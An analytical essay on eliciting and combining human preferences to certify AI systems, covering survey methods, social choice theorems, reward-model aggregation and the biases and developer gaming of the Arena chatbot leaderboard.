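Two methods can produce similar weights but different limits on acceptable risk. ISPOR's *Study Finds Best-Worst Scaling Comparable to Discrete Choice Experiment* (2016) reports this for hip replacement. Best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst features of a single option, gave weights comparable to those from a choice experiment but a different maximum acceptable risk. This can happen because the limit is the ratio of the benefit's weight to the risk's weight. If one method gives a benefit weight that is 15% higher and a risk weight that is 15% lower, the limit rises by 35%.

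Other comparisons have been more reassuring. In *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues gave 982 members of the British public both a discrete choice experiment and a threshold task about preventive treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. They conclude that the two methods agree on the general magnitude of the acceptable risk of serious side effects. That may be enough for a regulator to judge whether people would accept a risk nearer to 1% or 10%, but not to choose between 2% and 3%.

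### Preferences that form during questioning

Many psychologists think that people often have no ready-made preference and instead work out an answer when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) provided the classic evidence in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the other. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer gamble. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

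People construct some preferences more than others when asked. Participants in the kidney study almost never wavered on the easy pairs, and the preference for saving more lives in the Moral Machine study appeared with every method. People seem to have firm views on some trade-offs and to improvise on others, especially unfamiliar or finely balanced ones. Unfortunately, a certifier mostly needs help with the finely balanced ones, since it rarely needs a survey to reject a system that is worse on every count.

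If people form a preference while answering a survey, there may be no underlying preference that a better questionnaire would reveal. A certifier can still ask which conditions, such as accurate information, time to think and a full set of options, produce an answer worth acting on. But choosing those conditions is a decision about procedure that someone has to justify.

### What people say and what they click

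Recommender systems largely infer what people want from what they do, which avoids hypothetical questions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's personalised feed, which favoured posts users were likely to click on, reply to or share, with a feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Anger was expressed in 62% of the political posts in the personalised feed, compared with 52% in the other feed. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked for them.

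A ranking based on what users said they wanted contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents. It may also have shown users more posts from their own side. Asking users what they wanted may therefore have introduced a new problem while correcting the problem with relying on their clicks.

Clicks are real choices, but they also reflect habit and ignorance. People can reflect before they answer a survey, though they may also try to present themselves well. In the Moral Machine, players favoured people of high status when they clicked, but not when they set sliders. Awad and colleagues suggest that the clicks may show an implicit bias that players would not want a car to act on. If so, the slider answers are the better guide. But a manufacturer that wants to know whether patients will wear a glucose monitor should look at what they do. Votes on chatbot leaderboards fall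 between survey answers and behaviour, because voters react to real chatbot responses but seldom have to rely on them.

### Testing the remedies

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days when the stakes are high. A single repeat reveals little about any one answer. If a person picks her usual option 86% of the time, her two answers will differ only about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so matching answers do not show that she is certain. Many repeats are hard to collect, and only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the larger study answered all 600 questions. Since people hardly ever changed their answers to the easy questions, it makes sense to repeat mainly those that seem close based on a person's own weights.

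Knowing whose answers stay consistent does not necessarily improve predictions. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) compares three kinds of model built from people's choices about kidney allocation, collected over two weeks. Models of individuals predicted better than models of groups or models based on how stable people's answers were.

Offering an "undecided" answer keeps a survey from recording indifference as a preference. But people can be undecided for different reasons, which *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2021) discusses. Someone who finds two systems equally good would be content for a certifier to pass either, while someone who finds both unacceptable wants neither to pass. A survey for a certifier should offer these as separate answers. Its wording also needs testing, as the dispute over "treat equally" shows.

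Asking people to explain themselves also changes what they say. Four of the 20 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then treated them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks like an improvement, since the participant had found a reason, but an interviewer's questions can also steer people, and the study had no group that answered without discussion. Six of the 20 lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and several wanted more information about the patients, which more discussion would not supply.

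Consistency checks are better at detecting carelessness than doubt. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, even on the pairs where they later contradicted themselves. Checks can also change who is in the sample. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of about 3,000 people from their first study for failing at least one attention check. One check required people to set three sliders to satisfy rules about numbers. People who are tired or bad with numbers may fail such a check even if they have as much of a view as anyone else on who should survive a crash.

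Letting people answer with a range is more promising. *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty* compares two surveys about solar radiation management, a little-known proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. One survey asked people for a single amount they would pay, and the other asked for a lower and an upper limit. The ranges fitted more closely with people's other views on the technology.

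A certifier can then check whether the decision changes within the range. IDx-DR and RetCAD, the two eye-screening systems, tie when one missed patient counts as much as 11.4 false alarms. If eye doctors put the figure between 9 and 15, their answers do not justify ranking either system first. If they put it between 15 and 30, IDx-DR is better across that whole range, and the certifier does not need a more precise figure. The range should include the differences between methods as well as the statistical error of one survey, since the glucose-monitor study shows that the choice of method can matter far more than that error.

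### Language models as respondents

Repeating questions, trying several methods and interviewing people all cost money, so researchers have begun to ask language models to answer in people's place. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a model, which answered a standard social survey as that person. The model matched about 69% of the person's answers. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85% as well as they did.

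That result is impressive, but it took a two-hour interview with every person, and the survey mostly covered familiar subjects. Results were weaker when the model received only a short description. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as Americans of various ages, races, incomes and political views, and to rate their feelings towards different social groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the answers varied too little and the relationships between personal characteristics and ratings were often wrong. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

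The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. But to be useful for setting a standard, a model has to match the spread of people's answers as well as the average. If simulated patients vary too little, the range of acceptable risk will look narrower than it is, and the cautious minority may disappear from it. A certifier would have to compare the simulated answers with those of real people on the same trade-off, including people from small groups, which requires much of the survey the model was supposed to replace. If the product under test is itself a language model, the simulated public may also share its blind spots.

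Simulated respondents are safer for testing a questionnaire. A developer can have a model answer a draft to look for confusing questions or a missing "treat equally" option, then give the corrected version to people.

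## How can many people's preferences be combined into one criterion?

Even if every patient, clinician and insurer gave steady and sincere answers, a certifier would still have to combine them into one criterion. Suppose the three groups rank three AI systems as follows.

| Rank | Patients | Clinicians | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose patients and insurers prefer AI system A to B, patients and clinicians prefer B to C, and clinicians and insurers prefer C to A. Every system then loses to another by two groups to one. Each group's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the certifier combines the rankings. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

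Voting in rounds would hide the cycle without removing it. If the groups vote on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they vote on B and C first, B wins and then loses to A. The system left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines which system wins.

### The theorems of Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. His theorem, which Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply to AI benchmarks, covers any rule that combines the rankings of at least two people over at least three options. If the people are members of a panel and the options are draft criteria for a test, Arrow's conditions are:

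- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, however badly the members disagree.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every member ranks one draft above another, so does the panel.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the panel's order of two drafts depends only on how each member orders those two, so a third draft cannot reverse it.
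- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences always become the panel's.

No rule meets all five conditions, but a rule can meet any four. Majority voting on each pair fails only social ordering. Letting one member decide fails only non-dictatorship, and listing the drafts alphabetically fails only weak Pareto.

The Borda count fails only independence. With three options, it gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three panel members rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If C withdraws, A beats B by three members to two. C's presence changes the winner even though all five members rank it below B, so the maker of B could win by entering a weaker version of its own product.

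In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem about lying. Suppose a rule picks exactly one winner for every possible combination of strict rankings, and at least three options can win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins, a panel member can sometimes get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. In the Borda example, one of A's supporters can turn B's win into a tie by falsely ranking C above B, and two of them can make A win outright.

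The theorem does not show how often lying benefits the liar. A liar has to guess how the others will vote, and in a survey of a thousand people one answer rarely changes the result. A panel of five that includes a manufacturer's representative is easier to manipulate.

### Preferences along a line

Real preferences often have more structure than Arrow's theorem assumes. Suppose five panel members have to agree on a minimum sensitivity for an eye-screening system, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from her ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the ideals are 80%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 95%, the median of 90% beats every other threshold in a majority vote. Nobody can gain by lying about her ideal when the panel uses the median. If the member who wants 80% claims to want 50%, the median stays at 90%, whereas the average would fall from 88% to 82%.

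The patients', clinicians' and insurers' preferences cannot all be single-peaked along the same line. If they were, no group would rank the middle system last, but each of A, B and C comes last in some group's ranking.

Taking the median works best for one number at a time. A panel that has to set both sensitivity and specificity usually can't arrange the options along a single line. It could vote on each separately, but *Aggregation*, a chapter of Stanford course materials, notes that the result can be inefficient, meaning that everyone would prefer some other combination to the one chosen. The median also ignores how strongly people feel.

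### Adding up gains and losses

Suppose a system makes 60 out of 100 people better off by 1 unit each and the other 40 worse off by 5 units each. A majority vote would approve it by 60 to 40, but a rule that adds up utilities would reject it, because the total change in utility is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140. Arrow's theorem covers only rules based on rankings, which leave out how much people gain or lose, so it does not rule out adding up utilities.

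A sum of utilities is meaningful only if one unit is the same for everyone, and people's choices cannot establish that. If an analyst divided the utilities of the 40 losers by 5, the new numbers would fit their choices just as well, but the total would change from 60 − 200 = −140 to 60 − 40 = +20. Inconsistent answers also shrink a group's estimated weights. This shrinkage cancels out in a maximum acceptable risk, which is a ratio of weights, but in a sum across groups it would make the inconsistent group count for less.

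The choice between IDx-DR and RetCAD can also depend on the scale, even when the survey answers are the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one missed patient is as bad as 24 false alarms to patients, 8 to clinicians and 4 to insurers. If a false alarm is equally bad for all three groups, the average is 12 false alarms per missed patient, just above the break-even point of 11.4, so IDx-DR is better. If instead a missed patient is equally bad for all three, a false alarm is 1/24 as bad as a missed patient for patients, 1/8 for clinicians and 1/4 for insurers. The average is 0.139, so one missed patient counts as 7.2 false alarms, and RetCAD is better.

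Each common scale has its own bias. Measuring preferences in money gives more influence to the rich, who can pay more for the same benefit. Analysts can also set everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, but this removes differences in how much people have at stake. With only two options, the sum then gives the same result as a majority vote, so the 60 people outvote the 40 again.

Even when everyone's utilities are measured on a common scale, a certifier does not have to combine them by adding. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone 2 units of utility with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but multiplying the utilities favours the first option. For each pair of people, one from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 under the first option and 3 × 1 = 3 under the second.

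### Accepting ties

Declaring A, B and C tied because they form a cycle does not get around Arrow's theorem, because how A and B compare then depends on C. A panel can rank one system above another only if every member does, and treat all other pairs as tied. This rule meets every condition except social ordering, because A may tie with B and B with C even though everyone prefers A to C. But any member can block a ranking, so most systems end up tied. This matters less for a certifier, which can pass several systems, than for a buyer.

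A panel could also break a cycle at random. Halpern and colleagues explain that a maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that no other mix of options would beat the lottery on average. In the cycle of A, B and C, each gets a probability of one third. Random choice may suit a chatbot, which can vary its answers, but a manufacturer could reasonably object to being refused a certificate by a random draw.

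### The voting rule inside a Bradley–Terry model

Developers often combine preferences without deliberately choosing a rule. They pool everyone's pairwise comparisons and fit one Bradley–Terry model, as if all the answers came from one slightly inconsistent person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting scores rank the options in the same order as theBorda count.

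The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. For each option a, they satisfy

average over b of 1/(1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b))) = average over b of the share of people who prefer a to b.

The right side is the option's average win rate, which is its Borda count on a different scale. The left side rises with u_a, so an option with a higher average win rate gets a higher score.

In the panel of five, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. Fitting the model gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. It predicts that 58% of the panel prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

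The equivalence is exact only if there is plenty of data, all pairs come up equally often, and each option has its own free score. Pairs that come up more often count for more in the average, so the sampling plan becomes part of the voting rule.

One model for everyone can still work well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. It can do harm when one group has a special stake in one option. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The model therefore learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the minority who need it. However, the Borda count also gives less weight to extreme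 preferences, which protects the majority from a small group with dangerous ones.

### When the fitted score contradicts the people

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) checks such models against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires a model to rank a above b if everyone prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the model returns that ranking. The panel of five has a majority ranking of A, B, C, but the fitted model returns B, A, C, so it violates the second axiom.

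When each option has its own freely chosen score, the model satisfies Pareto optimality. But a useful criterion must also score systems that nobody has compared yet, so developers calculate the score from a system's features. Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of features, the model can rank b above a even though everyone prefers a. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, and frequent comparisons and those between very different options influence the weights most. The fitted model can therefore contradict a unanimous preference between two options that differ only slightly.

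*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width above one. The "voters" in the paper can be written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and unanimity is more common among such principles than in a large crowd. The paper also shows that choosing the comparisons carefully can help. Under further assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the two items in every pair differ by the same amount and these differences cover all directions evenly.

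All these proofs use constructed examples, so they do not show how often the failures happen. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found a mistake in Ge and colleagues' proof, but it can be corrected without changing the result. Their method, which penalises a weighted sum for contradicting majorities or unanimous groups, reduced violations by 16% compared with the usual fit on a set of real human judgments. A certifier can also check for the worst failures directly, by listing the pairs on which everyone agreed and checking whether the fitted criterion orders each pair the same way.

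### How much welfare a voting rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility people can lose when a rule combines their preferences. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility any option could give people, divided by the average utility of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case for that rule. A distortion of 1 means the rule always chooses the best option, and a distortion of 3 means people might get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

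They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably she picks the option she likes better. With β = 5, someone with utility 1 for one option and 0 for the other picks the first 99.3% of the time.

For example, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from every other option. The other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. With β = 5, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks it about 38% of the time because its members hardly care. A therefore wins about half its comparisons, and so does every other option. A gives an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but someone who sees only the pooled comparisons can't tell which option is A.

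Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person answers one question and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Maximal lotteries achieve this bound. The Borda count, and so a single Bradley–Terry model, does worse. Its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4 for β = 5, and for large β it is at least about twice the bound. The same results apply to chatbot leaderboards that fit one such model to users' votes.

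These figures describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. A certifier should collect more than one comparison from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. A certifier can also ask about strength of preference directly by including a feature such as the risk of death in every question, but it must still assume that the feature matters equally to everyone.

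### Benchmarks as elections

A benchmark that combines several tests must also reconcile conflicting results. *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks as voters and the AI models as candidates. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks' rankings of the models differed, the more the overall ranking shifted after irrelevant changes. Their software for such tests, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), gives adding weak models as an example of an irrelevant change.

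Gordienko and colleagues treat metrics as voters instead. They found a cycle among three old models in results from the formal logic questions of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If less time and length count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of models and metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles but breaks independence, meaning that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. In one subject, adding the weaker model Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it.

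The figure of 51 includes every subject with at least one cycle, so it makes cycles look more common than they are. In a broader set of comparisons, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. It did so 100% of the time with three accuracy metrics, and 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. This matches Zhang and Hardt's trade-off, since metrics that measure nearly the same thing give a stable ranking but add little information.

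In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot and colleagues propose choosing a voting rule for its properties. One property is population consistency, which means that if two sets of tasks give the same result separately, combining them gives that result too. Each task or judge only has to rank the systems, so the evaluator does not need to put accuracy, speed and cost on one scale.

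However, voting ignores the size of each difference. A system gets one vote for causing far fewer serious errors and one vote for being a hundredth of a second faster. Choosing the voters also implicitly sets weights. In the table, time and length can outvote accuracy only because the evaluators included two measures of efficiency and one of accuracy.

Developers can also try to influence the election. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares training a model on some of a benchmark's datasets to bribing voters to rank a candidate higher.

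### Weights from stakeholder surveys

Waggoner's untested proposal to derive benchmark weights from stakeholder surveys leaves two steps of the calculation open to question.

Waggoner offers several functions for converting survey utilities into weights. If a group's utility is 2 for accuracy and 1 for speed, weights proportional to these utilities give accuracy 67% of the total. An exponential function gives it 73%, and a logistic function gives it 55%. The survey does not show which function is right.

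Waggoner calculates a group's utility for each metric by adding up the estimates for all the levels of that metric in the survey. Under a common convention for such surveys, these estimates add up to zero, so every metric would get the same weight. The difference between the best and worst levels would be a better measure, though it depends on the range of levels the survey covers.

As a first test, evaluators could rank the systems once with equal weights and once with survey weights, then check which ranking better predicts the systems people choose after using them.

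### Keeping disagreement visible

A certifier can publish results for each group instead of a single score that hides their disagreement. The table totals the errors of IDx-DR, RetCAD and an imaginary System X, using the invented exchange rates of 24, 8 and 4. System X missed 10 patients and raised 120 false alarms. Lower totals are better.

| Group | IDx-DR | RetCAD | System X |
|---|---|---|---|
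| Patients | 215 | 392 | 360 |
| Clinicians | 199 | 152 | 200 |
| Insurers | 195 | 92 | 160 |

Patients prefer IDx-DR, while clinicians and insurers prefer RetCAD. A single average would announce one winner and leave out the reason for the dispute.

The certifier can still rule out System X. Any weighting of the three groups gives an exchange rate between 4 and 24. RetCAD beats System X at rates below 11.4, and IDx-DR beats it at rates above 11.4. System X therefore never comes first, although it misses fewer patients than RetCAD and raises fewer false alarms than IDx-DR. This conclusion does not require a common scale between groups, because changing a group's scale has the same effect as changing its weight. Choosing between the remaining two systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, requires deciding whose preferences count more.

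A minimum that every group must accept would block the system that gives 60 people 1 unit each and takes 5 units each from 40 people. It would also protect the cyclist who gains nothing from a self-driving car. But it favours whatever is already in use. Suppose the existing eye-screening service misses 12 patients and raises 70 false alarms. Its totals are 358 for patients, 166 for clinicians and 118 for insurers. Each of the three new systems is worse than that for at least one group, so if every group has a veto, the existing service stays in use. A veto would also let one person's trivial loss block a large gain for everyone else. A veto is easier to defend for serious harms than for small differences in convenience.

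Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts, uses a softer version of this idea. According to Stanford's chapter, the system separates a note's general quality from approval by raters who share its political slant. A note appears only if its estimated quality passes a threshold, so support from one side is not enough. A certifier could likewise look for support across groups, but the method might miss a small group's objections if they do not follow the main political divide.

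Siththaranjan and colleagues tested another way to preserve disagreement, using comparisons in which some raters judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others judged how harmless they were. An ordinary model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers instead estimated a range of scores for each answer and ranked the answers by a score near the bottom of the range, that rate fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

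### Who decides how much each group counts

No survey can determine how much each group should count. Waggoner mentions population size and institutional priority as possible grounds, but the method doesn't supply the weights. If each person counts equally, patients will have most of the influence because they far outnumber clinicians. Counting each group equally would let an industry gain influence by splitting its trade association in two. Weighting groups by what they stand to lose seems fairer for safety criteria, but someone has to compare their losses.

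Pooling all the answers still involves deciding how much weight each group gets. The developers of ACAS X treated vendors, pilots' associations and authorities as one expert, so a group's influence depended partly on how many comparisons it answered, and the people who sent the invitations in effect set the weights.

A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, is better placed to set these weights than a test laboratory or a manufacturer. It should set them before anyone sees the results, because anyone who already knew the error counts could choose weights that make a particular system win. In the invented eye-screening example, if a false alarm is equally bad for everyone, equal weights for the three groups give an exchange rate of 12, which favours IDx-DR. Counting clinicians twice lowers the rate to 11, which favours RetCAD.

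## What do human votes and ratings measure when they are used to evaluate language models?

The best-known ranking of chatbots comes from the votes of visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed AI models and see their answers side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the site when it had about 240,000 votes, and found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes. It is now a company and says it supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, including developers whose models it ranks.

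### From votes to a score

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and puts the results on a scale borrowed from chess, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)).

The table shows four of the leading models in the week to 29 November 2026. Its data come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家. Some models ran at different effort settings in the two rankings.

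| Model | Text score | Text rank | Web-page coding score | Coding rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1 | 1769 ± 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 3 | 1765 ± 14 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 5 | 1820 ± 11 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 8 | 1822 ± 15 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first for text, is 25 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, ranked eighth. Under the formula, that lead gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected win rate of 53.6% among votes that pick a winner. For coding, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon.

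The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. Since November 2025 Arena has also published a rank spread, the range of places a model could occupy given all the models' intervals. Gemini 4 Carbon's true text score could be as low as 1517, and three other models in the top ten have intervals that reach above that, so it could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which votes came in, not for biases that voters share, which Arena has to find and correct one at a time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it had inserted into ordinary chats. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, and Arena now adjusts for both biases.

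### Length, style and false claims

The best-studied habit is a liking for long answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, the chance that A wins becomes

σ( β_A − β_B + γ × (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B) ),

where σ is the logistic function, the β's are the models' strengths, the L's are the lengths of the two answers and γ measures how much voters favour length. The division makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Li and colleagues also included headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

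Correcting the score can take away credit that a model deserved. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers may also be better answers, for example because they show the reasoning. Whether the correction is appropriate also depends on the task. Arena switched its search ranking back to uncorrected scores in August 2025 after noticing that style affected votes differently in search.

Developers can customise a model to suit voters' preferences. In April 2025 Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 to Arena, where it took second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the submitted version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

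Voters find accuracy harder to judge than style because they often ask questions they can't answer themselves. In July 2026 Arena published a check of more than two million factual claims from real conversations. Software extracted each claim, and AI search agents estimated how likely it was to be true. Across models, accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the scores from votes, so a high score is poor evidence of accuracy. Most of the top-voted models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. Voters can favor a less accurate model without preferring falsehoods, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but doesn't help the user, and a long answer gives the reader more facts but also has more chances to be wrong.

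Arena now offers a combined ranking that gives accuracy a 25% weight, though users have to switch it on. Arena chose that weight, so the ranking also reflects Arena's own preference about how much accuracy should matter.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Llama 4 drew attention to how developers prepare for the Arena ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only the best result. In the three months before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 variants and Google tested ten. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

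Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Estimates of the size of this effect differ. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality between variants, and that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports Arena on the part of the gain that comes from luck. If 50 variants were equally good and each score had an interval of ±10, the best score would on average be about 11 points too high.

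Larger gains require variants that differ from each other. A developer who picks the best of those has found a model that voters like more, and later votes will confirm its score. That seems fair if the score is meant to show what Arena's voters like, but it is a problem if readers take the score as a measure of general quality, because a developer with 27 attempts can fit the voters' tastes more closely than a developer with one.

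Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap. A 17-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52.4% for the higher-scoring copy, so the experiment casts more doubt on the ranks than on the scores.

Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at about 9% when it was 40.9%. But the 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

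Training on more Arena data can help a developer do well on Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't carry over to human votes because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, which makes some carry-over likely, but their experiment doesn't measure how much.

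Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. It keeps a public list of retired models and normally gives all public models an equal chance of appearing. But developers may test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw a model before its score is final. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. A certifier would need both of these requirements, because otherwise an applicant could keep submitting variants until one passed by luck.

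### Voters are getting harder to please

A certificate, unlike a ranking, depends on whether an answer is good enough, and the closest measure of that on Arena is the "both are bad" vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

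If a certifier had required such votes to stay below 20%, those unchanged models would, on average, have passed in 2023 and failed in 2024.

The same voters (identified by network address) became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of more critical visitors does not fully explain the change. Harder questions are another possible cause. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for language, topic and difficulty, but their data did not include the text of the questions, so a shift in the questions that the labels missed could still have contributed.

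They also tested using the trend in votes on other models as a correction, since voters became harsher towards nearly all models at once. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A certifier could make the same kind of correction by having raters judge a fixed older system alongside each new one. It is less clear that the certifier should, since a pass mark tied to a 2023 system would ignore a real preference if people expect more from AI because better AI exists. The certifier could keep the old system for comparison and raise the pass mark on a date announced in advance.

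### Who votes

The vote log that Chen and colleagues used records the language of each question but not the voter's age, country or occupation. The mix of voters can change which answer wins. Suppose that 60% of younger people prefer answer A and 70% of older people prefer answer B. If nine in ten voters are young, A gets 57% of the votes. In a population with equal numbers of both, A would get 45%. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would not move the result toward 45%. Real groups can differ widely, as patients and professionals did in Boone and colleagues' bowel-scan survey.

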